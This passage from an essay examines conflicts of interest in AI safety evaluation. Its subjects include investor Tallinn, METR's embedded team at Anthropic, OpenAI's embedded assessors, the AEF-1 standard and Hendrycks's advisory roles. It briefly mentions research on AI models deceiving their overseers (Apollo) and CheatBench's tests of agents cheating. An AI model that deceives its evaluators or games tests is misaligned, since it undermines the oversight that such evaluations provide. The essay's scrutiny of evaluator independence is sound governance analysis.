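Tallinn justified his investments to Semafor in 2023 by arguing that his money displaces money from people who do not care about safety. Suppose a company wants to raise $100 million and other investors would gladly supply all of it. If Tallinn puts in $10 million, he keeps out $10 million of theirs, and the company raises no more than it would have without him. But if the others would supply only $90 million, his money lets the company build more. The argument is weakest for an investor who leads a round, as he did at Anthropic, because a respected lead investor usually attracts others.

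In the same interview, Tallinn praised Anthropic for paying more attention to safety than its rivals, but he was himself unsure whether it, or anyone, should be doing such dangerous work. That March, he had also signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, something an investor trying to protect the value of his shares would be unlikely to do.

No special rule applied to Tallinn. The press has reported his investments for years and he has discussed them openly, so they were better disclosed than the shares Hendrycks held in Gray Swan. But a donor's interests can still affect other people. If Tallinn pays for future grants by selling Anthropic shares, the groups that receive them will have a reason to want the share price to stay high, even if he never mentions Anthropic to them.

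### METR's staff inside Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has had closer access to Anthropic than Hendrycks is known to have had to xAI. Under the terms in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team uses Anthropic's laptops, offices and internal tools, much as its own risk staff do. The team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which some regulators keep examiners inside the largest banks.

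METR publishes its own findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories that the two sides set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

On 5 November METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR took no payment for it, but Anthropic provided free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR had spent 11 weeks on the work, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, and held about 15 interviews with Anthropic employees.

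According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the study, a broader power than in the October announcement. The work had started in August, so older terms may have applied. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was able to disclose the removal and describe what kinds of evidence were missing.

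Readers therefore had to take some of METR's conclusions on trust, as they had to trust Hendrycks about xAI's tests of Grok 4. But METR explained its methods, what it could not show and how unsure it was, while Hendrycks gave no results or terms.

METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. The disagreement was mild, but the threshold was meant to prompt more caution, and an evaluator anxious to please the company could easily have left the point out.

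METR's personal ties to AI companies are harder to dismiss. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also worked from a shared research centre that hosted some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have a conflict of interest.

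Gyges's other objection is more serious. Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. If it did, METR would lose the access its work depends on, as Hendrycks would have at xAI. Anthropic would be embarrassed if a threat to withdraw access were published, but an evaluator might soften a finding without being threatened.

### OpenAI's four assessors

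In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that his company would also give outside evaluators employee-level access. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first assessors. They work within agreed limits and publish their own reports, but OpenAI may ask them to redact confidential information or delay publication.

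The nonprofit Transluce detailed its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and desks. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce can report which requests OpenAI refused. It will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it is not allowed to publish results about such models, even if the results are worrying.

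Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive the people overseeing them, has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, according to its report *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell the team only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to Apollo's announcement, quoted by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

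Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of what OpenAI had promised. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that by 4 December Apollo was saying OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which could leave Apollo unable to reach a firm conclusion. Apollo's willingness to complain a few weeks into the work is a good sign of its independence, but OpenAI still controls what Apollo can see.

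Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, has the most complicated position. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its part of the programme looks more like contract work than outside scrutiny. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025. If Anthropic still holds that stake, OpenAI's main competitor partly owns one of OpenAI's assessors.

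Transluce's complete findings go to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, so at least one body outside the company's management will see what the public cannot. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to the committee. This is a sensible safeguard, but Kolter leads the committee and has owned shares in Gray Swan, which also sells testing. If he kept them, Transluce would be taking its complaints to a part-owner of another company in its field.

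### Standards for independent evaluators

The most detailed standard, AEF-1, comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of 12 research organisations that Transluce founded and chairs. The forum published it on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Under AEF-1, a model's developer must not control the evaluator's organisation or finances. Evaluators must disclose conflicts of interest, including certain shareholdings and whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

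The AI Evaluator Forum went further on business ties in its open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The Forum wrote that AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators they host, or have other significant business with them, and that evaluators should not accept payment that depends on what they find. The letter allows ordinary fees and has no specific rule on personal shareholdings or on staff who change jobs. It would limit redactions to a set period and to purposes such as protecting trade secrets, privacy and public safety.

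Companies have adopted their own rules. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. OpenAI's protocols provide for disclosure of conflicts and for cooling-off periods, which usually means a wait before someone moves between an evaluator and a company it evaluates.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that staff movement is the weakest part of AEF-1. The employment question covers only people who work for the evaluator and the company at the same time, so it misses someone who left the company last month or hopes to join it next month. One METR evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic during the autumn assessment. METR disclosed this, but could still correctly answer "No" to the employment question. Tom Cunningham moved from OpenAI to METR and was then credited on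 a METR report that covered OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention his old job.

Older fields have stricter rules. The scientific journal PNAS treats interests as relevant for 48 months. The two main American heart associations also count ties to a company whose product competes with one they are assessing. A panel member with such a tie may join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations it affects.

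Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 does not require evaluators to disclose their donors' investments in AI companies. This matters because many evaluators refuse payment from developers and rely on donations instead. In an earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traces much of the Forum members' funding to the effective altruism movement. Refusing a fee removes the most obvious financial pressure, but an evaluator may still feel some if its donor owns shares in the company being evaluated.

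None of these standards changes who picks the evaluator. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) notes that AI companies either test their own models or choose the outsiders who do. It proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators. Companies would then have less chance to reward a lenient evaluator with more work, but someone would have to pay for the body and keep its staff free of conflicts.

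### Hendrycks's roles under AEF-1

CheatBench, the test of cheating by AI agents that CAIS released in September 2026, can illustrate how AEF-1 would apply to Hendrycks. AEF-1 is voluntary, and CAIS is not known to have adopted it. The example assumes that Hendrycks helped run the tests, that they included models from xAI and its rivals, and that he was still advising xAI at the time, as he probably was. The right-hand column covers a hypothetical case in which the same test took place a few weeks after he left his advisory posts.

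| What AEF-1 covers | Answer in September 2026 | Answer in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Control of CAIS by a company it tests | None known | None known |
| Shares in a company it tests | None in xAI; unknown for Meta | None in xAI; unknown for Meta |
| Staff who also work for a tested company or a direct competitor | Yes | No |

Answering "Yes" would still have let him do the work, but it would have obliged CAIS to disclose his xAI role beside the scores, which the Nature paper on Humanity's Last Exam failed to do. Token pay would not have exempted him, because the question is about working for a company, not about pay. He could have argued that an outside adviser does not "work for" a company, but that would be a strained reading for someone whose job is to help the company with safety.

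In December the answer changes to "No", although his knowledge of xAI and his friendships there would be much the same. Under a 48-month rule like the one at PNAS, he would have to keep disclosing the xAI role until November 2030. He would have to disclose the Gray Swan shares until about July 2028, if he gave them up when he said he would.

AEF-1 would not have applied to Hendrycks's most disputed decisions, because the Forum's standards cover only evaluations, and supporting SB 1047 and organising the statement against Anthropic were advocacy. The heart associations' rule would fit the statement better. Under it, Hendrycks could have explained to his colleagues why he thought Anthropic deserved criticism, then left the decision to people who did not advise its competitors. At an organisation as small as CAIS, this might have meant asking the board to decide, with any members who owned Anthropic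 shares stepping aside as well.

Under the September letter, however, Gray Swan probably does not qualify as an embedded evaluator, because it has too much other business with the developers. It sells testing and security products to several leading ones.

### Whether critics apply the charge selectively

Some supporters of AI safety laws believe that their opponents raise conflicts of interest to discredit them. Scott Alexander made a version of this complaint about the "trolls" who pursued Hendrycks in 2024. The belief has better support in what happened to Nathan Calvin, who had worked on SB 1047 for the CAIS Action Fund and later joined the youth group Encode.

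In October 2025 Calvin revealed that OpenAI had subpoenaed him and Encode. OpenAI was in a legal dispute with Elon Musk and wanted to know whether Musk was behind groups that criticised it. It also demanded Calvin's private messages about another California AI safety bill. Calvin denied that Musk was behind Encode and called the demand intimidation. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoena, pointing out that Encode had supported Musk's side in the case. Other nonprofits that had criticised OpenAI received similar demands.

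OpenAI had a fair question about funding, but Encode could have answered it in a sentence, and OpenAI did not need Calvin's messages about a bill. A small group that expects legal fees whenever it criticises a large company may keep quiet, in which case the company gains from raising a conflict of interest whether or not one exists.

Selective scrutiny can also mislead when every accusation is true. Suppose ten people testify for a bill and ten against it, and five on each side own shares whose value it would affect. If reporters investigate only the supporters, the public will learn of five real conflicts and conclude that only the supporters are compromised. In 2024 the people who publicised the director's shares in Gray Swan showed much less interest in Fei-Fei Li's startup.

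The way to correct one-sided scrutiny is to ask the opponents the same questions, not to stop questioning the five supporters. Legislators had a reason to know that Hendrycks owned shares, whoever complained about them. A committee could easily have every witness on a bill declare any relevant shares and any paid or unpaid roles before speaking.

Some of the scrutiny comes from people who care about AI safety, including several who objected to Epoch's secrecy about FrontierMath. Some of the objectors had helped write FrontierMath's problems. Bak-Coleman is a less friendly critic, who dismisses warnings that AI could destroy humanity as "crank claims". Readers who suspect that he wants to find fault with organisations that take those warnings seriously can still check METR's own disclosure that one of its evaluators was talking to Anthropic about a job.
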